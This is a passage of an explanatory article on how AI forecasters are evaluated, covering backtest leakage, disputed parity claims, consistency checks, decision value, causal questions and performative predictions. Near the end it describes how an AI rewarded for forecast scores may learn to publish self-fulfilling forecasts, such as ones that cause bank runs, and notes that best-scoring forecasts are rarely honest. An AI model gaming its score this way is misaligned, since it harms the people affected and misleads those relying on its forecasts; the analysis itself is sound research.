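A backtest can also reward gambling, because one event may decide many questions at once. For example, an AI might have to forecast US policies in 2025 using only what was known in September 2024. Suppose each policy has an 80% chance under a Republican president and a 20% chance under a Democrat, and the election is a toss-up. The honest forecast is then 50% for every policy, which earns a Brier score of 0.25. An AI that assumes a Republican win forecasts 80% and gets a better score, about 0.16, because the Republican won. It would have scored about 0.52 if the Democrat had won, so the gamble does worse on average. But when developers test many systems with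 different leanings, one that happened to lean the right way will probably come first. Paleka and colleagues recommend running backtests from several starting dates so that no single event decides the ranking.

### How much a small leak is worth

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, calculate how much leaks inflate scores. In their model, a leak moves the forecast part of the way from where it would honestly have been towards the outcome. If the honest forecast has a squared error of e and the leak moves it a fraction w of the way, the remaining error is (1 − w)²e. The leak therefore reduces the error by

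e × w(2 − w).

Suppose a model would forecast 40% without any leaked information about the outcome, and the event happened. Its squared error would be 0.36. If a news story the model partly remembers moves the forecast halfway to the answer, to 70%, the squared error falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. Leaks also help most with surprising outcomes, where the error without the leak is large.

Zhang and Stadie then planted leaks by training two copies of an open-weight model on news-style documents about 988 questions. The two sets of documents were the same, except that one stated the outcomes. One document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

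Many developers look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this comparison can't detect leakage reliably. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised any answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by 0.044 to 0.061. As a model's knowledge goes out of date, its scores get worse on later questions, which produces the same pattern as leakage.

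Similar scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a backtest is clean either. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without search. The four Claude models did slightly worse on questions from before the cutoff than on later ones. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, scored 0.211 before the cutoff and 0.183 after (lower is better). But the older and newer questions may differ in difficulty. The Claude models also did relatively well on heavily traded questions before the cutoff and relatively badly on them afterwards, which could mean that they remembered some of the famous outcomes.

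Zhang and Stadie test for leakage by looking for a sudden jump exactly at a model's cutoff, since knowledge goes out of date gradually, or by comparing the model with a similar one that cannot have seen the answers. They found a jump of 0.078 at the December 2025 cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They found no significant leakage in five other models, but those tests could easily have missed leaks smaller than 0.05, and in some cases leaks of nearly 0.1.

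### Two claims of parity

Two well-known claims that AI had matched the best human forecasts relied on differences far smaller than that. The first came from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) presented FiveThirtyNine, a bot that used GPT-4o to search for news and weigh the arguments on each side. On 177 resolved Metaculus questions, the bot's accuracy was 87.7%, with a margin of error of 1.4 points, and the Metaculus crowd's was 87.0%, a difference of about one question. Accuracy usually means the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, however confident they were.

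The project's technical report also gave Brier scores of 0.0934 for the bot and 0.0952 for the crowd. The bot was ahead only after Platt scaling, the formula that makes forecasts more extreme. Its score before scaling was 0.0999. The team did not apply the formula to the crowd's forecasts, and FutureSearch suggested that a fair test would treat both the same way.

Readers of *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong, also suspected leakage. One example question was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024, and a reader reported in the comments that they had searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with a cutoff of October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but included updates from 19 April 2024. The bot's code checked the dates of articles, but this article's metadata also gave the 2022 date, so the bot could have seen such pages, although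 the reader did not show that it had.

The AI researcher Danny Halawi then ran the bot's code on 324 other questions, all of which opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, so the bot trailed the crowd by about as much as it beat someone who answered 50% to everything. Halawi also found that GPT-4o knew who had become Speaker of the House in late October 2023, which a question in the Metaculus dataset asked about. One failed replication isn't conclusive, but the original lead was only 0.0018, and the bot was 0.054 behind in Halawi's test.

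Alur and colleagues presented stronger evidence for Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster. In a backtest on ForecastBench questions from July 2024, it scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111, where lower is better (p = 0.15). On an updated version of the set, it scored 0.110 and the superforecasters 0.115 (p = 0.09). The AI still scored better after the team applied Platt scaling to the superforecasters' forecasts, even with the exponent that gave the superforecasters their best score.

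To look for leakage, the team had a language model flag search results that seemed to contain later information, then checked 502 results by hand. The model had flagged 16 of the 25 real leaks in this sample and wrongly flagged 65 other results. The team estimates that about 1.65% of all search results contained a leak. They then changed a simpler version of the system's forecast to 50% on every question with at least five flags. This raised its Brier score by only 0.0007, from 0.1159 to 0.1166, much less than the full system's lead of 0.0034 over the superforecasters. The test is reassuring but can't account for leaks that the model failed to flag.

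A larger leak made another model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, appear to beat the market. On 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, it scored 0.108 (lower is better), ahead of the market price (0.111) and every other model the team tried. However, 17% of its news searches had returned information from after the forecast date, affecting 57% of the questions. On the same questions, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126, worse than the market. A weighted average of its forecasts and the market price, with about a third of the weight on the AI, scored 0.106, so the AI still improved on the price alone.

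In the team's live test on 64 markets, where leakage was impossible, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.100 and the market price scored 0.111. The sample is too small to show which was better. The test suggests that the system's skill doesn't come from leaks, but it can't show that the system matches superforecasters, because none took part. The live tournaments of 2026 are much better evidence that AI has come close to the best humans.

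### Why a model can't pretend not to know

Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date is easy, but it does not seem to stop the model from using what it knows about later events. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) describes a test of nine models on 470 resolved Metaculus questions, in which the prompt set a pretend cutoff before any of the questions had resolved. If the models could ignore what they knew, they should have done equally well on events before and after their real cutoffs, but a 52% gap in Brier scores remained. Some of the gap might remain even with perfect forgetting, because the events before the real cutoff were also closer to the pretend one, and nearer events are usually easier to forecast. That seems unlikely to explain all of such a large difference.

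Telling a model to ignore later events affects what it writes but doesn't remove what it learned about them in training. The model can leave those events out of its reasoning and still assign the true outcome a higher probability than it would have without that knowledge.

Newer benchmarks use only events from after the models' training and control what the models can find by searching. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) introduces one called FABench, in which AI agents forecast the answers to 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. The agents can search about 20 million news pages that the web archive Common Crawl saved before that date. They can also search the live web, but a separate model first reads each page and withholds it if it seems to contain information from after that date. This model, which isn't given the question or the answer,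 withheld 16% of the pages.

In the BTF-2 benchmark, the AI searches web pages saved while the question was still open. These pages can't contain the answer, but the AI can't find anything that wasn't saved. Agentic Time Machine instead lets agents search the live web through a filter that is given the answer. The filter can block a legitimate old forecast because it matches the answer. For example, it blocked a forecast of award nominations that was published two days before they were announced.

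FABench appears to have little leakage. Without search, the best model's Brier Index was 55.0, only 5 points better than always answering 50%, so the models probably didn't remember the outcomes. Searching only the news archive, which contains nothing from after 1 July, gave agents about four-fifths of the improvement they got from searching both sources. The best agent, built on GPT-6 Astra, reached 58.4. On 54 questions that also had a Polymarket price, six models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 above it, but that is too few questions to rank forecasters this close together. The question writers could see some of the outcomes, which may have influenced what they asked.

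A strict cutoff also limits how far ahead backtested forecasts can reach. GPT-6 Astra's training data end in April 2026, so a clean backtest in December can test its forecasts only about eight months ahead. The longest forecast horizon in FABench is 184 days. To backtest 30-year forecasts today, developers would need a model trained only on text from before 1996, and its results would reveal little about current models. A reader suggested to FutureSearch that Google could train a large model on web pages from before 2014, then have it forecast the next decade and learn from the results. FutureSearch replied that it would try something similar, but that the model would learn partly how to forecast and partly what had happened.

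### Checking answers against one another

Evaluators can check whether a forecast about 2050 is consistent with the same forecaster's other answers long before they can score it for accuracy. This works even for an AI that forecasts better than any human, because the check depends only on the rules of probability.

Suppose an AI gives event A a 60% chance and "A or B" a 40% chance. These forecasts are inconsistent, because "A or B" happens whenever A happens and so must be at least as likely as A. One way to measure the inconsistency is to treat the forecasts as prices for contracts that pay $1 if the event happens. A trader sells the AI a contract on A for 60 cents and buys one on "A or B" from it for 40 cents, which leaves the trader 20 cents ahead. If A happens, both contracts pay $1 and the payments cancel. If only B happens, the trader receives another $1. If neither happens, neither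 contract pays. The trader makes at least 20 cents in every case. Traders call a guaranteed profit arbitrage, and its size shows how inconsistent the forecasts are.

Inconsistency also makes forecasts less accurate. Changing these three forecasts to 50% each, the closest consistent set, would lower their total squared error whatever the outcome.

| What happens | Error of 60%, 50% and 40% | Error of 50%, 50% and 50% |
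|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Only A | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Only B | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.77 | 0.75 |

But someone who knew nothing about A or B might give the same new forecasts. Removing the contradiction improved the score slightly without adding any knowledge. A forecaster could also give A and B each a 1% chance and "A or B" a 2% chance. These answers are consistent, but they would be badly wrong if A and B were both likely.

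*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), by Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, turned the arbitrage idea into an automatic test. A program takes ordinary forecasting questions and creates related ones, such as the opposite of a question or a combination of two. It then measures how much a trader could make from the AI's answers. The researchers found that AI forecasters with more consistent answers tended to be more accurate, as measured by Brier scores. They also released a set of questions about events up to 2028, which lets people measure consistency years before they can measure accuracy.

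The correlation makes consistency useful for spotting weak forecasters. It may be less useful for choosing between two strong ones, especially if their developers have trained them to give consistent answers. A developer could make a forecaster pass every check by adjusting its probabilities to fit together, as in the table, without improving the research behind them.

FiveThirtyNine failed simple consistency checks. A LessWrong reader asked it whether Iran would have a nuclear weapon before 2030, 2040 and 2050, and it answered 35%, 30% and 30%. The probability can't fall as the deadline moves back, because a weapon before 2030 is also a weapon before 2040. Another reader defended the answers because, for example, regulation might become stricter after 2030, but that wouldn't change whether Iran had a weapon before then. A third reader got answers between 10% and 78% to different wordings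 of much the same question. Phan and colleagues had acknowledged that the bot's probabilities were not always consistent, and noted that prediction markets have the same fault.

The bot also gave a 15% chance that two California teams would meet in the 2025 NBA finals. This was impossible because all of California's teams play in the Western Conference, which sends only one team to the finals. An AI that answered 15% for every wording of the question would be consistent but still wrong.

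### Forecasts decades ahead

People have a mixed record at long-range forecasting. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that the accuracy of the experts in Tetlock's early research fell towards chance about five years ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, examined estimates that experts made in 1988 and 1997 of the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that national borders would change over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time on topics where specialists had no short-run advantage. Some people can therefore forecast some subjects decades ahead, but the study covered subjects where change is rare, which are easier than most to forecast over long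 periods.

Researchers who can't wait 25 years for an outcome can score forecasters by how well they predict the answers of other good forecasters. *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), by Karger, Monrad and colleagues, proposes having two groups of skilled forecasters work separately and rewarding each forecaster for coming close to the other group's median forecast. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and answer honestly, the best way to predict its median is to estimate the true probability. In an experiment on questions whose outcomes became known, forecasters rewarded this way were about as accurate as those rewarded for matching the outcomes.

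The method discourages people from using evidence that others don't have. Suppose Ana finds a report that raises her estimate from 10% to 30%, but she expects the other group to miss it. She would still score best by answering about 10%. An AI that forecast better than every human would also lose points wherever it disagreed with a human group, even if it was right.

Developers already use a simpler form of scoring by agreement. Alur and colleagues compared the AIA Forecaster's forecasts with prices in 1,750 markets that were still open. The average squared gap between forecast and price was 0.052 with search and 0.091 without it, in line with the system's results on resolved questions. But a forecaster who copied the market price would get a perfect score of zero. Metaculus tried to improve a GPT-4.1 prompt automatically by testing it against its community's forecasts. The new prompt produced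 forecasts closer to the community's than the original did, but it did worse in a live tournament, averaging 2.8 points per question compared with 4.7 for the original.

Replacing the human group with several AI models wouldn't help much if the models make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues found that the errors of different models had an average correlation of 0.62 on events after the cutoff. Wang and colleagues describe a film whose opening weekend fell short of every published forecast. Searching for more evidence led the models to the same wrong consensus.

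Developers can't safely assume that an AI with an excellent record on three-month questions will also do well at thirty years, because a short-term record can hide large long-term errors. Suppose the true risk of some disaster is 2% a year, and an AI estimates it at 1%. Over three months, its forecast is 0.25% and the true risk is 0.5%, which adds only about 0.000006 to its expected Brier score. Over thirty years, its forecast is 26% and the true risk is 45%, which adds about 0.04, more than the gap between superforecasters and the best AI in 2024. Detecting the error from three-month forecasts would take roughly 4,000 independent questions about similar risks. Even that assumes the risk stays the same for thirty years, which three-month questions can't test.

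## What a better probability is worth to a decision

A more accurate forecast is worth something to a decision-maker only if it leads them to act differently. Meteorologists have long used a simple model to work out when it does. Someone can pay a cost C to protect against an event that would otherwise cause a loss L, as a fruit grower might run heaters on a night when frost could kill the blossom. If the event has probability p, going without protection costs pL on average, so the grower should protect whenever

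p > C / L.

This cost-loss rule assumes that protection works completely and that the grower cares only about average costs. If the heaters saved only half the fruit, the threshold would double.

### Accuracy and usefulness

Suppose running heaters costs a fruit grower 1 a night and frost on an unheated night destroys fruit worth 10, so the grower should run the heaters when the chance of frost is above 10%. Frost comes on 20% of nights. Forecaster A says 20% every night, so with A's forecasts the grower always runs the heaters and pays 1 a night. Forecaster B says 5% on half the nights and 35% on the other half. Both are perfectly calibrated, but B has the better Brier score, 0.1375 against 0.16. With B's forecasts, the grower runs the heaters only on the 35% nights. The other nights cost an average of 0.5 in lost fruit, so the average cost across all nights is 0.75.

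If the heaters cost 5, the threshold rises to 50%, and neither forecaster gives a probability that high. The grower loses 2 a night on average with either one, so B's extra accuracy is worth nothing.

| Cost of protection | Threshold | Average cost with A | Average cost with B | Saving from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20% | 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
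| 3 | 30% | 2 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 50% | 2 | 2 | 0 |

B helps only growers whose threshold lies between 5% and 35%. The saving is largest at 20%, where A's forecast favors neither choice.

A forecaster with a better Brier score can also be less useful. A third forecaster might say 12% on nine nights out of ten and 92% on the tenth. This forecaster is also calibrated and scores 0.102, far better than B. But a grower with a 10% threshold would run the heaters every night, as with A.

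If thresholds were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the average saving from switching forecasters would be exactly half the difference in their Brier scores, multiplied by the loss. For A and B that is 0.5 × 0.0225 × 10, or 0.1125. On a decision with $1 million at stake, a Brier score improvement of 0.01 would be worth $5,000 on average, far more than an AI forecast costs. But actual decision-makers each have their own threshold, so some would save much more than the average and many would save nothing.

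### Rare disasters

The mismatch between a forecast's score and its value to a decision is worst for rare disasters. Suppose protection costs 1, the loss is 1,000 and the true risk is 0.5%. Protection is worth buying when the risk is above a threshold of 0.1%, so people should buy it. If they rely on a forecast of 0.05%, they won't, and they will lose 5 on average instead of paying 1. Yet this error adds only 0.00002 to the expected Brier score. Saying 45% when the true chance is 50% adds 0.0025, over 120 times as much, and changes the decision only for someone whose threshold lies between the two. The logarithmic score does better here because it penalises the first error slightly more than the second (0.0070 against 0.0050). But under either rule, only a very long record would reveal the first error.

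Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) got around this in *ForecastBench-Sim* by using simulated worlds that they could replay. For rare events they used Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity. They paused 15 cities at two dates each and ran each one forward 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a plane crashed in 12 of the runs, the true probability of a crash was about 1.2%. They then gave 24 language models a written report on each city and scored the forecasts against these probabilities.

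On 940 questions about events with a true probability of 5% or less, the true probability averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, with more capable models overestimating less. If protection costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20, it is worth buying when the probability is above 5%. Someone who relied on a forecast of 10% would therefore pay 1 each time to avoid an average loss of 0.3. Part of the overestimate arises because the researchers picked events they knew to be rare, while the models had only a partial report and could not identify those events from it. A fairer test compares the models with a forecast based on the average rate in other cities, and 16 of the 24 models did better than that.

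Yes-or-no questions can also hide large errors about how bad a disaster will be. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested models on forecasting series that grow fast and may then turn, such as epidemics and hyperinflation. In long-range forecasts of the strategy game Freeciv, more capable models did better on the Brier score but worse on a score that covers the whole range of possible values. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end Brazil's hyperinflation, but still projected the trend forward and gave a middle estimate about seven million times too high.

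In later tests, Lee and colleagues did not confirm that stronger models do worse at this in Freeciv, but they found that models set the upper end of their ranges too low. On 1,339 measles seasons in US states between 1928 and 1962, cases 20 weeks ahead exceeded the models' 75th percentile 82% of the time, when the rate should have been 25%. A hospital that prepared for the 75th percentile would have run short in about four seasons out of five. The two findings are compatible if forecasts are too low in most seasons and far too high in a few.

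### When the condition carries news

Unlike the grower, who already knows what heaters do, a minister choosing between policies usually doesn't know what each would achieve. De Neufville argues that this makes the probability of a single outcome hard to use. Decision-makers also need to know what would make the outcome more or less likely, which requires conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a recession if taxes rise.

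A conditional forecast can be accurate and still lead to a bad decision, because the condition is also evidence about other things that affect the outcome. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of Democrats deciding whether to nominate Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez or Gavin Newsom for president. Suppose the party would be more likely to choose Ocasio-Cortez, a socialist, during an economic crisis, when voters would also be more likely to turn against a Republican government. In the invented numbers below, a crisis has a 50% chance. The party would nominate Ocasio-Cortez in 80% of crises and 20% of normal years, and Newsom otherwise.

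| Chance of winning | Ocasio-Cortez | Newsom |
|---|---|---|
| In a crisis | 80% | 85% |
| In a normal year | 30% | 45% |
| Conditional forecast (if nominated) | 70% | 53% |
| Causal forecast (effect of the choice alone) | 55% | 65% |

Newsom is the stronger candidate with or without a crisis, but the conditional forecast gives Ocasio-Cortez a higher chance of winning. If the party nominates her, there is an 80% chance of a crisis, so her conditional chance is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%. If it nominates Newsom, the chance of a crisis is only 20%, and his conditional chance is 53%. The causal forecast uses the same 50% chance of a crisis for both candidates, because the nomination doesn't cause the crisis.

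Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that an AI could build causal forecasts by making a conditional forecast for every combination of relevant circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a team of people but manageable for an AI. The method works only if the list of circumstances covers everything important that affects both the choice and the outcome, and leaves out consequences of the choice. For instance, holding the nominee's fundraising constant would hide one of the ways a better candidate wins.

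At least one company already tries something like this, according to Alexander, but nobody has studied how well it works. A user can also ask an AI for the causal forecast. FutureSearch added this as a feature after reading a draft of the Astral Codex Ten post. No one will be able to score its answer about the nomination directly, because only one of the two candidates can run.

### Decision markets

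The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use markets to compare their options. In a decision market, people trade on how well each option would turn out, and the organisation chooses the option with the best price. Trades on the other options are cancelled and refunded. The prices are conditional forecasts, so they can mislead in the same way as the nomination forecast, and traders also have a reason to be dishonest.

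Suppose a company will launch whichever of two products has the higher probability of success in a prediction market. The market prices are 75% for product X and 20% for product Y. One trader knows that the true chances are 80% and 70%. The market pays traders for how much they improve the Brier score of the forecast, but only for the product that the company launches. If the trader corrects both prices, the company launches X and the trader expects to earn 0.05² = 0.0025. If the trader leaves X alone and pushes Y up to 76%, the company launches Y, the worse product, and the trader expects to earn 0.5² − 0.06² = 0.2464, almost a hundred times as much.

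Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011), showed that a decision market can guarantee that honest forecasts earn traders the most on average only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The company could launch the favourite with 95% probability and the other product with 5%, then divide each payment by the probability of that launch. A trader who improved the forecast for the 5% option would earn 20 times the usual amount if the company launched it. Because the larger payment offsets the smaller chance, the trader can expect full reward for improving both forecasts, whichever product is ahead, and has nothing to gain by steering the choice.

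Choosing at random also helps with the first problem, since picking a nominee by lottery would reveal nothing about the economy. But the organisation has to be willing to take an option it thinks is worse. A government could accept that for a pilot scheme, but probably not for a war. If an option had only a 1% chance of being chosen, the market would also have to multiply payments on it by 100.

An AI that gives a one-off forecast has no money at stake, so it doesn't have the traders' incentive. Developers could recreate that incentive by training the AI on the results of decisions it had influenced, because the AI would earn rewards only for the options people chose.

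### Replaying a game

Alexander reports that around November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions and found that it did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The models seemed not to fully understand conditional questions. To measure this better, the institute used Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, trade and fight. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and play on from the same point.

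*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), an earlier paper with the same title as the November one, sets out three kinds of question. For a plain question, the forecaster estimates how likely something is, given a report on the game so far. A conditional question adds a fact about what happens later, and the answer comes from games in which that fact came true without the researchers intervening. For a causal question, the researchers edit the saved game, for example by giving a civilisation 500 gold or making it a republic, and see what follows. The paper reports only pilot results for causal questions.

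The November paper tested conditional questions on a larger scale, using eight games that the researchers paused at turn 60 and replayed 1,000 times each. The models made a forecast, received one later fact and forecast again. When the fact should have changed the probability by more than five points, the models adjusted their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often adjusted too much or too little, and on average the second forecast was no better than the first. The models' average squared error, measured against the true conditional probability, was 0.119. Ignoring the fact and using the average rate from other games gave an error of 0.064, and no model had a lower one.

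This doesn't show that the conditional step was the main difficulty. On plain Freeciv questions with a true probability between 5% and 95%, every model also did worse than a forecast of the average rate from other games, so the second forecasts started from poor first ones. The researchers also used the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could control it and gave the models no search or other tools, so the best scaffolded forecasters might do much better.

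AI did better on a causal question with a well-understood mechanism. Lee and colleagues simulated an epidemic among 5,000 people and asked how many more would catch the disease if a vaccine reached 25%, 50% or 90% of them on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models did better. But without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat a textbook epidemic formula that used the same report, so the formula would have served a health ministry better than most of the models.

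*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a separate, larger Freeciv test with 475 games and 11 kinds of edit. It also used placebo edits, which should have had little or no effect. Most of the 11 models predicted the direction of an edit's effect better than chance, but they predicted its size poorly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is the score for predicting no effect, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08, and nine models scored below −0.3. The models changed their forecasts about as much after placebos as after real edits. Chance differences between replays can't explain the negative scores, because a forecaster could always get 0 by predicting no change. One of the models scored +0.13 when given a manual of the game's rules and a set of tools, so better forecasts were possible from the same reports.

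When acting costs nothing, a decision-maker only needs to know the direction of an effect. Applying the cost-loss rule also requires knowing its size, because a policy's benefit can be smaller than its cost.

Li, Yu and colleagues also had four models advise another AI playing the game. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 improved the player's score by 1.40 and 1.28 points compared with letting it review its own plan. Kimi K3, which made better plain forecasts than either, lowered the score by 0.66. Four advisers are too few to establish a pattern, but the games show how a forecast can fail to help. In one, the player treated a conditional risk of losing cities as a certainty. Opus corrected the mistake and had the player spend its remaining gold on one well-placed defender, which saved two cities. In another, Sol recommended a tax rise to pay for defences against an attack that never came, and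 the player's research suffered.

### Forecasting real experiments

Outside games, the best causal tests are randomised trials, in which researchers decide at random who gets a treatment and compare the results. A *Nature* study led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar found that models such as GPT-4 can predict the results of many social science experiments, according to the economist Steve Bickley. In 70 US survey experiments, the models were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts, but they overestimated the size of the effects. Survey experiments mostly measure answers to questions, while policy usually aims to change what people do.

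*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) covers a much wider range of interventions. Vivalt gave models economists' plans, registered before their trials, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. To prevent leakage, the models had no search access and were tested on results that came out after their knowledge cutoffs. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 0.8 points on a test where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Most real effects are small, so a low error alone is weak evidence of skill, but Astra also clearly beat two simple rules.

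| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| No effect | 0.040 |

The models' ranges were also informative. About 80% of results fell inside their 80% ranges, and effects with wider ranges were harder to predict. These are the best results so far for AI as a guide to policy effects, though Vivalt compared the models with simple rules, not with experts' guesses. The models also made very large errors on a few papers, which the average doesn't show, and a government that wants advice on one programme can't know beforehand whether the prediction will be that far off.

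In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) closely examined two trials that encouraged people in Sweden and rural Ghana to get a COVID-19 vaccine. They had models predict whether each participant would get vaccinated, then calculated the effect of each treatment from those predictions. In the part of the Swedish trial held back for testing, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points, or about one extra person for every 21 offered the money. Four models trained on related studies gave estimates of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. A government relying on one of these models could adopt the scheme as very good value or reject it as counterproductive, depending on which model it used.

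Training the models on a pilot sample of a fifth of the participants made their predicted vaccination rates much more accurate. In Sweden it also reduced the squared error of their individual forecasts by 15–17%, compared with giving everyone in a treatment group the same probability. But the models still estimated the effect of the payment at only 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points, close to the 1.6 in the pilot. Batistoni and colleagues calculate that an effect of five points changes the Brier score by only about 0.002. A model can therefore score well by predicting who is likely to get vaccinated while providing almost no information about the payment's effect, which is what the government needs to know.

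These results don't contradict Vivalt's. Batistoni and colleagues used GPT-4o and four open-weight models, which are much weaker than GPT-6 Astra, and had them simulate people one at a time instead of asking them for the effect directly. Their trials were also too small to distinguish a good forecast from a guess of no effect. *Predicting Causal Effects from Natural Language Queries using Structured Representations*, by Martinelli, Piriyatamwong and colleagues (2026), describes a third approach, which is to build a system specifically to predict effects from existing trials.

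A larger test, the Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, is due to start this month. It will offer $500,000 for forecasts of social science trials whose results have not yet been reported. Entrants will receive each trial's plan and must submit their forecasts by March 2027. The organisers expect to announce the winners in January 2028. Anyone can enter with any method, so if enough specialists take part, the contest could show whether AI predicts the effects of policies better than they do.

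## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A frost forecast doesn't affect the weather, but a forecast about people can change the outcome because people read it and react. If a newspaper gives a bank a high chance of collapse, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the collapse, making the forecast self-fulfilling. If a health agency forecasts a measles outbreak, enough parents may vaccinate their children to prevent it, making the forecast self-defeating. Researchers call both kinds of forecast "performative", meaning that publishing them changes the chance of the event.

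The proof that honest forecasts earn the best expected score assumes that the forecast has no effect on the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) finds that McCarthy stated this assumption outright in a 1956 paper, while most later work leaves it implicit.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose the chance of a measles outbreak is 60% if the agency forecasts 0%, and each ten points added to the forecast persuade enough parents to vaccinate their children that the chance falls by five points. If the agency forecasts 60%, the chance falls to 30% and the warning looks exaggerated. Only a forecast of 40% matches the chance that results from publishing it. A forecast of 100% would protect the most children by lowering the chance to 10%, but its expected Brier score would be worse, at 0.90 compared with 0.24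 for the honest forecast of 40%.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people who ask an AI about future risks want self-defeating answers of this kind. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that doctors similarly predict an illness in order to prevent it. Still, an agency that published 100% every year would soon lose its readers' trust, and its warnings would stop working. It could instead publish its honest forecast of 40% together with the chance of an outbreak if nobody acts.

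### A bank run with two true forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard mathematical account of such forecasts. One of its examples is a lender that rates an applicant as risky, charges a high interest rate and so makes a default more likely. The paper judges a model by the outcomes that occur once people act on its predictions. A model is performatively stable if no other model would predict those outcomes better. It is performatively optimal if it has the smallest error of any model when each is judged on the outcomes it would itself cause.

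An invented bank shows how far apart these can be. Let the chance of a run, given a published forecast f, be

0.05 + 0.95f².

A forecast f is accurate if it equals the chance it produces, which here means f = 0.05 + 0.95f². The two solutions, called fixed points, are 1/19 (about 5.3%) and 100%.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 0.0500 |
| 2.7% | 5.1% | 0.0487 |
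| 5.3% | 5.3% | 0.0499 |
| 50% | 28.8% | 0.2500 |
| 90% | 82.0% | 0.1544 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

Over many such banks, a forecaster who always said 5.3% would be perfectly calibrated, and so would one who always said 100%. But only the second would have a perfect Brier score, because that forecast would make a run certain at every bank. The score gives no extra credit when a bank survives. If training rewards an AI for the scores of its published forecasts, the AI may learn to favour predictable outcomes over good ones.

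Ordinary retraining leads to the other fixed point. Suppose the newspaper publishes 50% for a large group of banks, and 28.8% of them suffer runs. It then publishes 28.8% for the next group, and 12.9% suffer runs. As the newspaper repeats this, the frequency falls to 6.6%, then 5.4%, and settles at 5.3%. Any starting forecast below 100% ends up there, because each update matches the forecast to the previous group's frequency and ignores the effect of publishing the new number. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a stable point if predictions affect outcomes weakly enough and the measure of error has a suitable shape. Without these conditions, it may never settle.

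Sometimes no published forecast can match the probability that results from publishing it. Suppose a central bank rescues a bank whenever the published chance of a run exceeds 50%, and the actual chance is 10% with a rescue and 80% without one. No forecast then matches the actual chance, because forecasts up to 50% lead to 80% and higher forecasts lead to 10%. A matching forecast, called a fixed point, always exists if the actual chance changes without jumps as the forecast changes.

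A forecaster also needs a great deal of influence to get a perfect score by causing runs. If depositors reacted four-fifths as strongly, the chance of a run would be 0.05 + 0.76f². A run would then follow a forecast of 100% only 81% of the time, and the forecast would score 0.19, much worse than an honest forecast of about 5% would score. It is hard to think of a forecaster with enough influence today, but an AI that nearly all depositors consulted might have it.

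### The limits of proper scoring

The same problem arises outside banking and with scoring rules other than the Brier score. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations where only one forecast would come true but a different forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people respond, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In the table, for example, a forecast of 2.7% scores slightly better than the honest 5.3% because it calms depositors and makes the bank's survival a little more certain.

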